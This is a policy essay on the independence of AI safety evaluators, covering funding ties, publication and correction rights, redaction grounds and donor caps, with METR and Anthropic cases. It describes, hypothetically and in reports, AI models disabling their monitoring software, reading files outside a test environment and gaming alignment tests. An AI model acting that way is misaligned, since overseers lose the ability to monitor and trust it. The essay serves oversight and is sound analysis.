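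They found ties for 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Editors and referees also had ties. An editor with recent industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of those articles disclosed this.

The most common tie in these figures was past collaboration, so they don't show that companies paid for half of the research. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee may not regard that as a competing interest. But public records also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

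Bak-Coleman and colleagues came closest to measuring which questions went unasked when they compared industry ties across topics. Articles with industry ties were overrepresented in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines, and scarce in research on platform dynamics. This fits the worry that companies would rather have scientists study users' mistakes than the companies' products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists worked on or supported scientists who already preferred those topics. Industry ties may also be scarce in research on platform dynamics because it includes a good deal of work on network structure, some of which needs no help from a company.

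*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas et al., 2025) is the largest recent count for AI research, covering about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of papers acknowledged industry funding. Twelve percent of those papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

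Counts like this depend heavily on how a tie is defined. In an earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas mention, 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Their own figure of 10 percent covers only funding that a paper acknowledges, and leaves out everything since 2022 as well as NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences. A high citation count shows that other researchers noticed a paper, but doesn't show that its findings favoured the funder. Companies may simply fund better researchers, or give them computing power that others lack.

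Researchers who don't accept funding from large technology companies describe a different obstacle. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of such researchers, surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026). Among the AI researchers who took part, 72 percent called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. For example, companies may block access to the part of a system that makes the decisions, so outsiders can't test it for bias.

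The survey covered only Coalition members, so it can't show whether researchers with company funding have better access or feel pressure over what they publish. The Coalition also campaigns on these problems, so its members were probably more likely than other researchers to report them.

The Coalition also complains that American government agencies have cut grants, that some foundations fear political retaliation, and that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate the remaining funding. In its view, these funders prefer research on distant, existential dangers to research on present harms such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. Its members compete for the same money, so they aren't neutral. The growth in AI safety funding doesn't show that donors took money away from research on present harms.

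Part of the complaint is a disagreement about which dangers matter most, and a donor that funds research according to its own view isn't suppressing anything. But when one donor supplies most of the money, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety, its choices can still greatly affect what gets studied. If few researchers have looked for a particular harm, the lack of published evidence is a poor reason to think the harm is rare.

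## Corrections after publication

An evaluator that wins the right to publish a report may still have no right to correct it. Suppose the hypothetical institute has published its figure of 14 failures in 100 runs. Two months later, one of its researchers suspects that in a few other runs the model switched its monitoring software off and back on before the test checked it, so the true figure might be 19.

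She has to reread the logs to find out, but they are the company's confidential data, and the institute deleted its copy when the access agreement ended. Even if her notes are enough to settle the matter, the contract requires the institute to submit "any publication" for review, including a one-line correction. The wrong number would stay uncorrected during a 60-day review. The company has also quoted the figure of 14 in its system card, which the institute can't edit.

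If a company must approve an institute's corrections before they are published, some will be delayed more than others. The company would probably approve a correction in its favor the same day, but it has little reason to hurry over an unfavorable one. So even if the institute's errors are as likely to flatter the company as to hurt it, the flattering ones stay in print longer.

Outsiders find many of the errors in ordinary research by checking the data. When the evidence is redacted, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, only the evaluator or the company can find mistakes in it.

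### METR's two reviews of the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

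METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at that sentence. Five of the 16 had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate because 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent and one had given no direct answer.

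No outsider could have caught this, because the Opus 4.6 system card disclosed the five initial answers and the follow-up but not what each person replied. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the information and let METR publish it, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

METR had bigger objections than the miscount. The lowest answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40 percent chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw none. Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the results to help rule out a higher risk level, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers. It had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Anthropic's argument also didn't address the possibility that the model might speed up AI research dangerously without fully automating it.

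METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood that day. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would state that one survey respondent had never directly answered and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. It dropped the two criticisms that these changes would address and kept seven others. The changes would correct Anthropic's description of the survey, but to fix the survey itself Anthropic would have had to run it again with better questions.

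METR published both versions and recommended the original because it "represents our review of the report as originally received". In the original summary, METR reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated summary, it reports no issues with the presentation, but a footnote explains that this depends on a revision Anthropic has yet to make. Anyone who quoted the updated summary without the footnote would be crediting Anthropic with that revision too early. METR had done the same in March with its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, pointing readers to the one on the version it first received.

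The updated version also has some value. If an evaluator published only its original criticism, a company would get little credit for fixing a mistake. With both versions available, readers can see the mistake and what the evaluator would think of the report with the mistake fixed.

The arrangement still depended on Anthropic in two ways. First, METR described the changes it expected but quoted no written commitment with a deadline. Second, METR promised a further review if changes to the public report affected its opinion. If Anthropic's veto also covered that review, METR could keep its promise only with Anthropic's consent. Anthropic did allow METR to say throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR wrote that it wanted future arrangements to limit Anthropic's control to redaction.

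The review also took about two months to reach the public. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May. On 7 April, Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The system card started from the February report and concluded that the new model didn't dramatically change the picture on automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its readers could not have known that METR thought the evidence behind the February report was inadequate. An error in one safety document can easily carry over into the next, which is a good reason to allow corrections before the full review is ready.

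### The Eleos findings in Anthropic's system card

The same system card includes findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Eleos had interviewed two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview 259 times and run automated tests. The card described the results twice, first in Anthropic's short summary and later in a longer list of findings in Eleos's words. On 8 April, a day after publication, Anthropic recorded in the changelog that it had corrected Eleos's findings in both places "to reflect the most recent version of their report".

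Anthropic most likely used an old draft by mistake. It fixed the problem quickly and disclosed the correction. But the changelog entry omits the earlier wording, which findings were wrong and whether Eleos asked for the change. A reader who had downloaded the card on 7 April would have to compare the two files line by line to see what had changed.

Anthropic has written more informative entries about its own results. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the old and new figures for a test score that Anthropic lowered from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. It also gives both wordings of a commitment that Anthropic narrowed from "all future models" above a certain level of ability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment, and anyone can check that against the older document. Anthropic could just as easily have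 done the same for Eleos, whose reputation depends on what the card attributes to it.

A publication can also omit an outside contributor entirely. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then two days later added a note on what the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the biology tests.

Even the corrected Eleos passages show why an evaluator needs space to report its findings in its own words. Anthropic writes in its summary that Eleos's assessment "(in our view) largely corroborates" its own findings. The two agree on several points but clearly differ on at least one. Anthropic found that the model's reports about itself tended to match its behaviour, and that it stood out for preferring complex tasks. Eleos found that, among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted what it chose. The model tended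 to say it preferred complex tasks but didn't choose them over simple ones.

Both could be right, since Eleos tested intermediate versions and the two organisations used different methods. But Anthropic left this difference out of its summary. It also wrote that Eleos had found the model less suggestible than "past models", while the findings printed under Eleos's name compare the model only with Claude Opus 4. Readers can see this because Anthropic also printed the longer text. If the card had contained only the summary, Eleos would have needed either Anthropic's cooperation to correct it or its own platform and permission to publish there.

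### Honest corrections and pressure

Companies often have good reasons to ask for a correction, because they know their own systems best. If the company writes a week after publication that five of the 14 failures came from runs with the wrong settings, the institute should check the claim as it would a comment on a draft. If the company is right, the institute should publish the corrected figure, even though the change is convenient for the company.

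But if the company asks the institute to replace "14 of 100" with "rarely" because the number will alarm people, it hasn't identified an error. The institute could print the company's objection next to the finding, but it has no reason to change the finding. If the company adds that it would find it hard to discuss access to the next model while the report is online, it is applying pressure, even if the rest of its letter has merit.

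A company may find a genuine error and use it to demand that the evaluator withdraw the whole report. Boots did something similar before publication, when it used minor flaws to attack Betty Dong's thyroid study. Medical journals deal with this by correcting a paper if an error leaves its main findings intact and retracting it if nobody should rely on the findings. The journal's editor decides, not the sponsor. A report on an evaluator's own website has no such editor, so the evaluator has to set the rule in advance and follow it when a company complains.

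A correction is easier to trust when it makes its publisher look worse. In April 2026, three days after publishing its assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had tested its monitoring system. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the simulated attacks had covered one key component, not the full system. The correction made the testing look less thorough. Anthropic also left the first version online at a separate address, so readers can compare the two.

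Most requests are harder to classify from outside, so it helps if the evaluator discloses them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for changes made before publication in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October under terms that predated Anthropic's announcement of 15 October. They disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and reported that it had redacted nothing. They also said that they had made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered their conclusions. An evaluator could attach a similar statement to every correction made after publication. Showing the old wording next to the new would make the statement more useful, because readers would not have to rely on the evaluator's judgement that a change was minor.

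### What an agreement should say

The most important contract term is the evaluator's right to correct a published report without asking the company for consent again. If the correction uses only information the company has already cleared, the evaluator should be able to publish it immediately and notify the company at the same time. For example, correcting a published figure from 14 to 19 reveals no secret that the first figure didn't. If the correction needs new confidential details, the company could have a few working days to redact them, after which the evaluator may publish.

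Companies may worry that an evaluator would use this right to add new criticism and call it a correction. The agreement can prevent that by defining a correction as a change to a statement already in the report and to any conclusion that depends on that statement. New tests and topics would go through the normal review.

Even when the correct figure is confidential, the evaluator should be free to say that the published figure is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. This matters most for heavily redacted reports, because a company could otherwise keep an error in print by marking the evidence of it confidential.

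These measures only help if the evidence still exists, so the agreement should require the company to keep the logs and other records behind the findings for a fixed period, perhaps two years. The evaluator should be able to consult them throughout that period, even if its other access has ended. The company can store the records more safely than a small institute could, and the evaluator can read them at the company's offices. The evaluator should keep its own scoring sheets so that it can tell whether the records have changed. If privacy law requires the company to delete personal data, it can keep the rest of the records.

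Each version of the report should have a date and stay online, with a link from the old version to the new one. A note at the top should record what changed, why, and who asked for the change. The institute's note might read:

> 12 May: We changed "14 of 100 runs" to "19 of 100 runs". We found the error ourselves when we reread our logs, and the company did not ask for the change. The 3 March version is still available.

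If a correction note names whoever requested the change, a company might be reluctant to report real errors, because readers could suspect it of interfering. Including a specific reason, such as "five runs used the wrong settings", should remove most of that suspicion. The note would also give a company a reason not to ask for a number to be replaced with "rarely".

The agreement needs a separate term for the company's own documents, since the right to correct a report doesn't extend to a system card that quotes it. The evaluator should approve any summary of its findings before the company publishes it, and the company should link to the evaluator's full text and correct any misquotation within a few days. Companies will still want to interpret outside results themselves. For example, when a partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that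 environment, Anthropic reported the incident and rated it as low severity. That is fair as long as readers can tell whose rating it is and the partner is free to publish a different one.

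## Where legitimate review ends and suppression begins

Companies that hold back a finding nearly always give an acceptable reason. Knoll said it had protected patients from a flawed thyroid study, Meta cited children's privacy, and Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up its competitors. Some of these reasons may have been sincere. Outsiders can rarely see a company's motive, so they have to judge a restriction by what they can observe, starting with whether the stated reason covers everything the company removed.

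### Accepted grounds and how far they reach

Protecting personal data is the least controversial reason to withhold material from publication. Customers' messages or passwords in an evaluator's logs should not appear in a public report. But the evaluator can nearly always leave out identifying details and still report the finding, for example by writing that the model revealed the private details of three customers. Very small groups need more care, because a description such as "the only patient at the clinic with this disease" identifies someone without naming them.

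Legal privilege keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers confidential so that the client can ask for advice frankly. In American law, it protects the exchange but not the underlying facts. A company can withhold its lawyer's memo about the 14 runs in which the hypothetical institute's model switched off its monitoring software, but copying a lawyer on the email that reported those failures doesn't make the failures privileged.

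Delaying publication is justified when a paper describes an unpatented invention, but the delay can be short. American law gives inventors a year after publication to file for a patent, though most of Europe has no such grace period. Inventors in the United States can also file a provisional application, which needs no formal claims and can be little more than the draft paper. UMass Chan Medical School considers a review of up to 90 days brief.

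Trade secrets are harder to identify. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Many training methods qualify. An embarrassing fact qualifies only if it would be useful to a competitor, not merely because customers would react badly to it. A company can argue that even a failed test is useful, because competitors who know about it can avoid wasting months on the same method. That is a reason to remove the description of the method from a paper, but not the fact that the test failed.

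In computer security, researchers who find a weakness usually tell the maker first and publish once the maker fixes it or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. AI evaluators need the deadline even more, because a company may never fully stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. An evaluator that agrees to wait for a complete fix might wait forever. In the meantime, it can usually report that the safeguards fail, and how often, without publishing the prompt that defeats them.

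Details that would help someone cause serious harm may have to stay secret indefinitely. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus, for example, will still be dangerous in ten years. This reason for secrecy covers the instructions, and sometimes the test questions, but not the finding that a model supplies the instructions. It is also easy to abuse, because a company can call almost anything dangerous and readers can't inspect what it withheld.

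### Three existing standards

American export controls clearly distinguish reviewing research from controlling its publication. They restrict sharing certain technology with foreigners, including foreign colleagues working in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (section 734.8 of the regulations) exempts the results of basic and applied research that scientists intend to publish. The results stay exempt if someone reviews the paper solely to protect patent rights and delays it only temporarily, or if the sponsor checks solely that the paper won't "inadvertently divulge proprietary information that the sponsor has furnished".

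A right to approve the paper goes beyond both purposes. Louisiana Tech University's contract checklist (2019) tells staff that sponsor review is fine, but that they lose the exemption if the sponsor has a right of approval. It also flags any contract that lets the sponsor claim the results as its trade secrets. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* gives the same interpretation of the rule and warns that any other right of review will probably end the exemption.

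The wording is worth borrowing for AI research. "Furnished" limits the sponsor to the secrets it supplied, so it can't claim the researchers' own measurements as confidential. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's reports was broader, since it could cover METR's calculations as well as Anthropic's data. "Inadvertently" is less helpful. It covers a secret included by accident but gives no guidance on one the researchers included on purpose because their finding depends on it.

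The rule allows a veto but takes away an exemption when there is one. Losing the exemption matters a lot to a university with many foreign students, but hardly at all to an institute whose work involves no controlled technology. The rule is also lenient towards the government. A federal agency may review its own scientists' work under "any appropriate system" it devises. Government-funded research can count as fundamental even if officials had a right to withhold permission to publish, provided the researchers have since met the conditions and are free to publish.

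Medical editors are more concerned with who controls the study. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements with for-profit or nonprofit sponsors that interfere with their access to all the study's data, or with their freedom to analyse it and publish "when and where they choose". Authors should declare any restrictions on submitting the paper, and a journal may ask to see the agreement in confidence.

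ICMJE (2026) revised its guidance on sponsor agreements in January, adding a section on data access. Under the new section, contracts for sponsored research should expressly give authors access to the data behind their results. According to the annotated text, if academics work with company researchers, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis.

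Most agreements to test unreleased AI models would fall short of the editors' standard. In autumn 2026 Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, so METR didn't fully control which evidence it analysed. The editors can enforce their standard by rejecting a paper, but METR publishes on its own website, where no editor asks to see the contract.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) principles for industry funding allow a sponsor to delay publication by at most 30 to 60 days so that it can remove its confidential information or apply for a patent. The sponsor has no right to edit anything else. While preparing the principles, the AAUP concluded that government and nonprofit grants raise the same issues, according to its *Report on Academy-Industry Relationships Published in Book Form*. That conclusion matters in AI safety because one foundation supplies most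 of the donations.

CAUT, the AAUP's Canadian counterpart, goes further. Its *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) limits delays to 60 days and allows them only for a compelling reason. CAUT rejects any clause that lets a funder change a paper's content or forbid researchers to say who funded it. It also asks for explicit recognition of an "absolute right" to disclose risks to research participants or the general public. CAUT's committee had investigated Nancy Olivieri's case a decade earlier, and such a clause could have helped her when Apotex threatened her.

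Apart from the exceptions for government, none of these standards lets a sponsor veto a paper. They are less useful on dangerous information, because they were written mostly with patents and clinical trials in mind.

### What the AI industry and governments recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, described the companies' approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum wants outside assessors to exercise independent judgement and report their results comprehensively. It also wants companies to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", protect sensitive intellectual property such as training data, and require confidentiality agreements. The document doesn't set out any right for assessors to publish, and it mentions protocols for sharing findings only among the areas that need further work.

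*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, for an international network of government AI institutes, starts from what readers need and makes openness the default. Under its guidance, evaluators should publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, their own ties to the developer and, nearly always, a confidence interval. For 14 failures in 100 runs, for example, the 95 percent interval is about 9 to 22 percent, which is far more informative than the word "rarely".

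ISED accepts three reasons for withholding material. Test questions may contain dangerous knowledge, attack methods may help criminals, and companies may train their models on any test that evaluators publish in full. Evaluators who withhold material for these reasons should still describe how they built and checked the test, perhaps with made-up examples.

ISED doesn't list commercial secrecy among its reasons, but this doesn't mean that governments have rejected it as one. The post mainly concerns the design of tests, which the evaluator usually owns. It doesn't discuss what an embedded evaluator should do with information about a company's training methods or computing budget.

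The Forum also addresses an earlier stage of the work, what assessors may see, while ISED addresses what they should tell others. An evaluator could follow both and still tell the public very little, because a company that shares only the "necessary" minimum has already limited what the evaluator can disclose.

### Seven questions about a restriction

These standards suggest seven questions to ask when a company or agency delays, cuts or stops a report:

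1. Did the agreement name the ground beforehand? A company that can choose its reason after reading the draft can usually find one.
2. Does the restriction remove information, or does it change the tone or the conclusions? A sponsor may have secrets to protect, but it has no secret interest in the word "rarely".
3. Is there a deadline? Without one, a delay can become a veto.
4. Who decides disputes? The answer is most reassuring if it is neither the company nor the evaluator.
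5. May the author disclose the cut? This is the AI equivalent of the medical editors' rule that authors should declare restrictions.
6. Does the conclusion survive? It should remain in the report, with enough evidence for readers to check it.
7. Would the company make the same cut to a favourable finding? If it wouldn't, it is protecting its reputation and not its information.

The questions measure different things, so the answers don't add up to a score. The second and seventh come closest to the definition of suppression, and a clear "no" to the seventh is enough to establish it, whatever the other answers are. The first, third, fourth and fifth measure how easily a company could suppress something and get away with it. The sixth measures the damage, which can be severe even if the company acted in good faith.

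Nobody can observe how a company would have treated a different result, so answering the seventh question requires indirect evidence. One check is whether the company has published the same kind of information when it was flattering. A company that advertises its computing power at a product launch can't easily claim that a similar figure in a safety report is secret.

An evaluator can also keep a record of the cuts a company makes. Suppose the company removes training details from eight of ten unfavourable reports but only two of ten favourable ones. If it treated both kinds alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. The company might reply that the unfavourable reports went into more detail about training, and the evaluator could check that by comparing the drafts.

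Four earlier cases show how the test works. The patent column assumes a contract with a fixed extension that ends when the sponsor files.

| Question | Patent delay | GPT-5 report (2025) | Acceleration assessment (November 2026) | NIST's unpublished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground named beforehand? | Yes | Not disclosed | No, the right covered any non-public information | No ground given |
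| Information only? | Yes | Yes, according to METR | Apparently | No, the whole report is missing |
| Deadline? | Yes | None disclosed | None for releasing the evidence | None known |
| Who decides disputes? | Rarely matters, because the delay expires | OpenAI | Anthropic | Government officials |
| May the author disclose it? | Usually | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Unclear, though one participant did |
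| Does the conclusion survive? | Yes, but late | Yes | Yes, but readers can't check most of the best evidence | No |
| Same cut to a favourable finding? | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

Delaying publication to file a patent is legitimate, but if the paper also reports a danger, the researchers should be able to publish that finding at once and hold back only the invention.

OpenAI's cuts to METR's GPT-5 report were mostly harmless, but its power over the report was excessive. METR's overall verdict on GPT-5 was reassuring, so OpenAI evidently asked for such cuts even when it had little bad news to hide. Anthropic also had more power than it used over the review of its August risk report by Jurkovic and colleagues. It could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and its feedback helped METR improve part of its methodology. Readers could be fairly comfortable with that review and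 still not want the same terms for the next one.

The acceleration assessment is harder to classify. It was published a week after METR's team finished its work at Anthropic, with its main conclusions intact and the cuts openly acknowledged. Companies that suppress findings don't normally do this. But Anthropic chose the ground for the cuts, applied it and made the final decision, so nobody else could check whether it had removed anything merely because it was awkward.

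It isn't obvious which result would have favoured Anthropic. Progress at twice the earlier speed alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it is good news for investors. A competitor could have used much of the redacted information whatever METR had concluded, so Anthropic might have made the same cuts to a report that found no acceleration.

Anthropic does worse on its own August risk report, whose public version sounded more confident than the private one. This fails the second question because the difference was in tone, and the fifth because Anthropic didn't tell readers about it.

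Withholding NIST's report is the hardest case to justify, because the danger of the 139 attacks was no reason to withhold everything else. The reported fear of a clash with the incoming administration is not an accepted ground for withholding research. The American export rule would help little here, because it lets federal agencies design their own review of their scientists' work.

### When a trade secret is the best evidence of danger

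Suppose the institute discovers why the company's model switches off its monitoring software. The company trains the model with an unusual reward scheme that makes it finish long tasks much faster than competitors' models. Monitoring slows the model down, so the scheme also rewards it for getting rid of the monitor. The scheme is both the company's most valuable secret and the best evidence that the next model, trained harder in the same way, will behave worse.

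The trade secret ground plainly applies, because the company supplied the information, has kept it confidential and would lose money if competitors copied it. But if the institute removes the scheme, readers learn only that the model failed 14 times in 100. They can't tell whether the failures came from an isolated fault that a software update will fix or from how the company builds its models.

Real evaluators face the same problem. Cotra points out that companies report results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. An outsider would need to know how the company trained its models to find out, and Anthropic, for one, treats that information as commercially sensitive.

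#### The company's case

Publishing a secret is irreversible. If the institute has misjudged the danger, it can correct its report, but the company's competitors will still know the reward scheme. The company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the research, and its competitors would get it for free.

The company can also argue that access depends on secrecy. Outside evaluators see training methods mainly because companies agree to show them. If one company lost a major secret this way, the others would show evaluators less, and the public would end up knowing less than it does under redaction. This is probably true today, but it depends on companies being free to refuse evaluators. The argument would be much weaker if companies had to admit them.

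The company's third argument is safety, which Anthropic also used to defend its redactions in the acceleration assessment. In the example, publication would tell every developer how to build a faster model that also disables its monitors, and some would accept the risk. But this argument gets stronger as the method gets more dangerous, so the company with the most reckless training methods would have the best excuse for hiding them.

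#### The public's case

People who never agreed to the risk may suffer the harm, while the company would mostly lose money from disclosure. CAUT's "absolute right" to disclose risks puts protecting those people first. It doesn't fully settle the example, because a right to warn people about a danger need not include a right to publish everything that causes it.

Openness also helps people find out whether the institute is right. Another researcher might notice that something other than the reward scheme causes the failures, or find a way to keep the speed without the side effect. Competitors may be about to invent the same scheme independently, and a published warning could stop them from repeating the mistake. Secrecy therefore slows the spread of both the dangerous method and the knowledge that it is dangerous.

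Medicine offers a partial answer. The European Medicines Agency generally treats clinical trial results as public information, while manufacturers can keep their production processes secret. Patients need to know what a drug does more than how it is made. This works because a drug stays the same after approval, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. A test of the current model therefore provides limited evidence about the next one, and a company's training methods may be the best guide to its future models.

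#### Disclosure to a regulator only

ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and independent oversight organisations, and for the developer. The institute could follow this by publishing the failure rate and sending the reward scheme to a regulator in confidence. The regulator doesn't compete with the company, so the commercial objection mostly wouldn't apply. A regulator with legal powers could also order the company to change its training.

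Drug regulation shows the harm in withholding evidence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the health service should offer a treatment, and it often redacts the evidence it has seen. Consilium Scientific, which campaigns for openness, complains in *Academic-in-Confidence data redaction must stop* (2022) that patients and doctors therefore can't see the full evidence on benefits and harms. It cites a 2021 study that called the volume of NICE's redactions "alarming". The antidepressant vilazodone is a clearer example, because the American regulator knew about negative trials that doctors couldn't read.

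Officials can also have their own reasons to keep quiet. After NIST's unpublished report and the pause in public reports from the American government's AI testing centre, no one can safely assume that a government will always warn the public about what it learns in confidence. The centre's reviews of advanced models are also voluntary, so American officials may receive evidence of a danger but have no power to act on it.

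Confidential disclosure to a regulator is better than none, partly because the regulator's files can become public later, as they did for antidepressants. If they are released after a fixed period, the company keeps its lead while the secret is most valuable, and later researchers can check whether the regulator and the evaluator judged the information well.

#### Dividing the fact

It is usually best to publish some of the information and share the rest privately. In the example, the institute should publish the 14 failures, say that they result from the way the company trains the model, and warn that the next model will probably be worse. Customers can act on this without knowing the reward scheme. The institute should give the scheme to a regulator and at least one other evaluator, who can check whether it explains the failures. The regulator could then warn other developers that seem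 likely to make the same mistake.

Confidential information should be public if people need it to protect themselves. Suppose a model disables its monitor only when a customer uses a particular setting, and the company considers how that setting works confidential. Customers need to know which setting to avoid, even if that lets a competitor guess something about the method.

The acceleration assessment met about half of this standard. METR published the conclusion, its uncertainty and a description of the missing evidence, but Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for that evidence.

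Separating the secret from the warning doesn't always work, because even a description of the secret can reveal it, as METR found at Anthropic. Someone other than the company should then choose between them, because the company loses from disclosure but bears only part of the danger. If the secret has mainly commercial value and the danger is serious, the warning should be published. If the secret would itself help people build something dangerous, telling only a regulator is the least bad option.

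## Funding arrangements and internal rules that protect publication

An institute can protect its findings in advance by choosing its funders and setting the terms on which it works. No single measure deals with every kind of pressure, and most require giving up some money, staff or access.

| Safeguard | What it mainly guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment from the company assessed | Fear of losing the next contract | Dependence on access and on donors |
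| Capping each funder's share | One donor's power to close the institute | Donors who share a fortune |
| Multi-year money paid in advance | Pressure before each yearly renewal | Pressure as the term ends |
| A pooled fund run at arm's length | A company choosing its own evaluator | The company's control of access |
| Disclosing funders | Hidden ties | Known ties that readers can't weigh |
| A standard publication clause | Vetoes and endless reviews | Heavy redaction |
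| Rules on contact with donors | Private pressure on staff | Friendships |
| Recusal | One person's conflict of interest | Conflicts the whole institute shares |
| Registering the plan before the results | Buried or reworded findings | Questions nobody registers |

### Taking or refusing company money

METR accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. METR's donors pay for its assessments, so the companies it assesses have no fee they could threaten to withhold.

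METR's published rule covers employees but doesn't mention investors. METR's listed funding includes support from Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Schmidt and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. METR would therefore have to turn down $100 from an Anthropic engineer but can accept a large grant from an early investor's foundation. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". He has a point about appearances, but an investor's foundation doesn't exert the same pressure as a company funding METR directly, because Anthropic can't cancel a Schmidt Sciences grant over a report it dislikes.

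Relying on donors also causes political problems. Many AI safety donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to the movement.

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. It argues that evaluation should grow into a normal industry in which evaluators earn a fair fee. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants and investments from a company Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without the second limit, a company could pay a modest fee for the test and reward a lenient report with a large grant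 for something else.

Neither limit removes the hope of another contract. Apollo can also take company money indirectly without breaking its rule, and it has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the companies' industry body runs. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with owners and a stated public purpose. Owners who want the business to grow will want more customers, and there are few leading AI companies to sell to.

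*Frontier AI Auditing*, with lead author Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its nearly 50 authors work for organisations that could do the audits, including METR and Apollo. METR's rule is the safer of the two for reports that the public relies on, but donors may not want to pay for every assessment if companies start asking for dozens a year.

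### Limits on one funder and money in advance

An institute that depends on donors can cap the share of its income that comes from any one of them. This is easy to write into a policy but can be ruinous to follow. If all the other funders together give R and the cap is a fraction c of total income, the largest funder can give at most:

cR / (1 − c)

About 96 percent of the roughly $50 million in donations that Epoch AI itemises came from Coefficient Giving, and everyone else gave about $2 million. If no donor could provide more than 30 percent of the total, Coefficient Giving would have been limited to less than $0.9 million, leaving Epoch AI with under $3 million. Epoch AI would then have been independent of its main donor but unable to do most of its work.

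The field as a whole has the same problem. By Manifund's count, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million in 2025. If every institute had the same mix of donors and a 30 percent cap, the total could not have exceeded about $224 million, well below the $566 million Manifund counted. A cap also fails if an institute treats funders as separate donors when their money comes from the same person, and three of the field's funders distribute Dustin Moskovitz's money.

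Most institutes would do better to keep enough money in reserve to run for a year without their largest funder. They would still depend on that funder, but they would have time to look for another, so a director could risk publishing something the funder wouldn't like.

*Multi-year funding paid in advance* works in a similar way. Suppose the hypothetical institute receives $3 million for three years. If the donor pays $1 million each January, the director has to think about the donor's reaction every autumn. If the donor pays it all at the start, she has to do so mainly in the last nine months or so, when she applies again. She can reduce the pressure further by arranging for her grants to end in different years.

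Donors who pay in advance can't withdraw if the work turns out to be poor. They can reasonably keep a right to reclaim the money for fraud or if the project closes, but a right to reclaim it for "unsatisfactory" work would restore the pressure that paying in advance was meant to remove. Donors who pay in advance also still choose the institute and perhaps the subject, and pooled funds try to solve that part of the problem.

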